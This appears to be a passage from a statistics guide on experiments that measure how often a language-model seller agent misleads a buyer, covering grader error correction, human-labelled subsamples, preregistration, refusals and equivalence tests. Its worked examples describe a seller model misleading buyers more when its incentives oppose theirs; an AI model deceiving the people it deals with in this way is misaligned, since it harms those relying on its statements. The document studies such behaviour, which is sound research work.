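The raw estimates would exaggerate this spread. With ten dyads per cell, each wording's estimate has a standard error of about 21 points, so the twenty estimates would have a standard deviation of about 23 points, even though the true effects have a standard deviation of only 10. An experimenter who didn't correct for this noise might conclude that the seller was much more sensitive to prompt wording than it is.

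### How a grader shrinks an effect or creates one

So far we have assumed that people read all 4,000 messages correctly. Suppose an automated grader reads them instead. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of misleading messages that it flags. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of honest messages that it leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the grader reports

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a true rate of 10% appears as 18%, because in every 100 messages the grader flags 9 of the 10 misleading ones and 9 of the 90 honest ones. A true rate of 20% appears as 26%. Both measured rates are too high, and the difference between them shrinks from 10 points to 8.

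A grader whose accuracy differs between conditions can also create a false effect. Suppose 20% of messages are misleading, whether or not the buyer has caught the seller and complained, and the grader's sensitivity is always 90%. If its specificity is 95% without a complaint and 85% after one, it will flag 22% of messages as misleading in the first case and 30% in the second. Being caught would then seem to make the seller less honest by 8 percentage points, even though the seller's behaviour didn't change.

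Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the two conditions, this gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 and (0.30 − 0.15)/0.75, both equal to 0.20. The false effect disappears.

The false effect would remain if we had checked the grader on a mixture of both conditions and used its average specificity of 90% for each. The corrected rates would then be 15% and 25%, a false effect of 10 points, which is larger than the one we started with. It grows because the correction divides by a denominator known as Youden's J. This division restores a real difference that the grader has shrunk, but it also enlarges any remaining bias.

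*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that a correction can make a comparison worse when it uses the same error rates for both models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The grader's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, which means it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, and no formula can do much to correct such labels.

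The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the grader's error rates in the human-labelled sample also apply to the messages we are correcting. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction remains valid when the share of misleading messages differs between the two sets, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether a message is really misleading. We could therefore label extra misleading messages from a condition where they are rare. But if those messages are more blatant than the rest, we will overestimate the grader's sensitivity.

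The error rates are themselves estimates, and they contribute to the uncertainty. With n graded messages, m₁ human-labelled misleading messages and m₀ human-labelled honest ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In the example with 20% in both conditions, suppose people label 100 honest and 50 misleading messages from each condition. The difference between the corrected rates would then have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of graded messages.

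This formula treats messages as independent, so an experiment with dyads needs to combine it with resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it resampled whole papers, drew new values for GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty, and applied the correction. We could do the same with dyads in place of papers, using separate error rates for each condition.

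### Letting a random sample correct the grader

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity. People label a random subsample of the messages from each condition, and we add their average disagreement with the grader to the grader's overall rate:

corrected rate = grader's average over all messages + average of (human label − grader label) in the subsample

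In our experiment, we randomly choose two dyads from each combination of wording, incentive and past. This gives 40 dyads, or 200 messages, per cell. People label these messages without knowing which condition each came from.

| Incentives and past | Grader's rate | Human correction | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, not caught | 56% | +4 | 60% |
| Opposed, caught | 34% | −9 | 25% |
| Aligned, not caught | 22% | −2 | 20% |
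| Aligned, caught | 26% | −11 | 15% |

In the last row, for example, the grader flagged 54 of the 200 sampled messages and people considered 32 misleading, so the correction is −22/200, or −11 percentage points.

Without the correction, being caught would seem to make a seller with aligned incentives slightly less honest, when it actually made the seller slightly more honest. The difference of differences is more robust, at −26 points before correction and −30 after, because most of the false flags that follow a complaint occur under both incentives and largely cancel. We couldn't have relied on this cancellation, because a grader might also treat the sales talk of a seller on commission differently.

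The method works even if the grader is badly biased, as long as people correctly label a random sample from each condition. If they label only the messages that look interesting, or reuse a sample from one condition for all four, the correction can fail. They also can't use the labelled messages to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on those messages than on the rest.

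A biased grader may still be too noisy to help. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version of the estimate, which multiplies every grader label by a weight λ. With λ = 1 it is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, so the experimenter can choose one that reduces the variance.

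Using λ = 1, and assuming that the grader's mistakes are independent from message to message, the difference of differences has a standard error of about 6.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly −44 to −16. The grader is clearly worth using here, because without it the standard error from the 800 sampled messages that people read would have been about 10.6 points. If people had read all 4,000 messages, it would have been 5.1 points.

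Arawjo's rule of thumb uses the squared correlation between human and grader labels. At 0.4, adding the grader makes the human labels about as informative as 1.5 times as many human labels alone. Below 0.2, the grader adds almost nothing. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-labelled items per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. Since our messages come in groups of five, we should count dyads, and 40 dyads is enough.

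The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives in about 37% of tests where no effect existed.

### What to report about the grader

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 largely agrees on the main things to report. Lee and colleagues ask for a corrected rate with an interval that reflects both the graded and the human-labelled samples. Fiedler adds sensitivity, specificity and J for each condition, and an interval for the difference in J. If that difference is clearly not zero, the conditions need separate corrections. Arawjo's checklist includes the grader's exact version and prompt, how the researchers chose the messages for human labelling, and how well the human raters agreed with one another.

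Official guidance is less detailed. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and use the same grader for everything they compare. Our false effect of 8 points shows why using the same grader isn't enough. The document also excludes tests like ours, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

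### Decisions to make before seeing the results

An experimenter who tries several graders, wordings and definitions of "misleading" can usually find a combination that gives an interesting result. Messing cites a study in which deliberately choosing the model, prompt and settings could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Experimenters can limit this freedom by preregistering, which means publishing their plan before they collect the data.

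For our experiment, the plan would specify:

- the difference of differences, in percentage points, as the main result
- the 20 wordings, the model versions and the grading prompt
- 800 dyads, with no early stopping because a result looks good
- how to treat refusals, malformed messages and interrupted games
- how large an effect would need to be to matter

The pilot should come first, and its data then stay out of the main analysis.

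Researchers can still make changes after preregistering a study. Hasani Balyani and colleagues preregistered 12,000 calls to four models and reported them separately from the extensions, which brought the total to 39,569. When they repaired their faulty decoder, they kept the original code so anyone could reproduce the old results and compare them with the new.

**Multiple comparisons**

Suppose we test four models and look for effects on misleading claims, evasive answers and promises. That makes twelve comparisons. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, we would still have a 46% chance of getting at least one result with p < 0.05.

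Lorè and colleagues corrected for their 96 comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results reported as significant. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with 0.05k/m, where m is the number of comparisons, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. With twelve comparisons, the first four thresholds are 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.0167. If the smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.007, 0.012 and 0.04, and the rest were larger than 0.05, the first three would count as significant. A single preregistered main result doesn't need this correction.

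**Refusals and malformed messages.** The conditions may affect how often these occur, so dropping them can bias the comparison. Suppose that after a complaint, a seller whose incentives oppose the buyer's refuses to write a sales message in 100 of 1,000 cases and misleads the buyer in 225 of the other 900. The rate of misleading messages is 25% if we drop the refusals, 22.5% if we count them as honest, and 32.5% if we count them as misleading. We should report the refusal rate separately and check whether the conclusion holds at both extremes.

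Malformed messages are different from refusals but need the same check. If the program retries failed messages, it should allow the same number of attempts in every condition. Lorè and colleagues excluded 39 dyads with errors, or 0.2% of the total, then repeated the analysis with the usable parts of those games included. None of their 96 conclusions about significance changed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues left Llama-3.3-70B out of their averages because it exceeded the 10% limit they had set in advance for messages in the wrong format. For our experiment, a difference in failure rates between the caught and uncaught conditions would be more worrying than a high overall rate.

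**Changes to the model.** An update to the seller's model partway through the study could look like an effect of the complaint, just as an update to the grader could. We should run the games in random order, so that any update affects all four cells about equally, and record each game's date. We could also rerun a few fixed prompts every day to detect unannounced changes.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (July 2026) sets out the GUIDE-LLM checklist. Researchers using it report the model's version, the date of access, the settings and the exact prompts, and state whether the model retained anything between interactions. Retention matters here because a seller that retained a complaint from another game would no longer be in the uncaught condition.

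### Claiming that an agent does not adapt

Suppose a different seller misled the buyer in 60% of messages before a complaint and 55% after one, with a 95% interval for the change from −16 to +6 points. The change is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the complaint had no effect. A fall of 15 points, which a buyer might well care about, is still plausible.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is an effect large enough to matter, instead of the usual assumption of no effect, and checks whether the data rule it out. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, say 10 points in either direction. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more and a rise of 10 points or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin.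 This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10.

The test should use the change under opposed incentives, where the seller has a reason to respond. A difference of differences near zero would not be enough, because general caution also produces one.

Our experiment is too small for this purpose. If the true rate were 60% with and without a complaint, and the effect varied across wordings by 10 points as before, the corrected change would have a standard error of about 5.4 points, and its 90% interval would extend 9.3 points on either side. The seller would pass only if the measured change were within 0.7 points of zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when there is no average effect, we would need a standard error of about 3.3 points, which would take roughly four times as many games and human labels. With only four wordings, the interval would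 typically extend at least 11.8 points on either side, however many games we ran.

Even if the result passed the test, the complaint could still have an effect under some wordings. If the true effects averaged zero across wordings, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about a third of wordings would have an effect larger than the margin, some making the seller more honest and others less.
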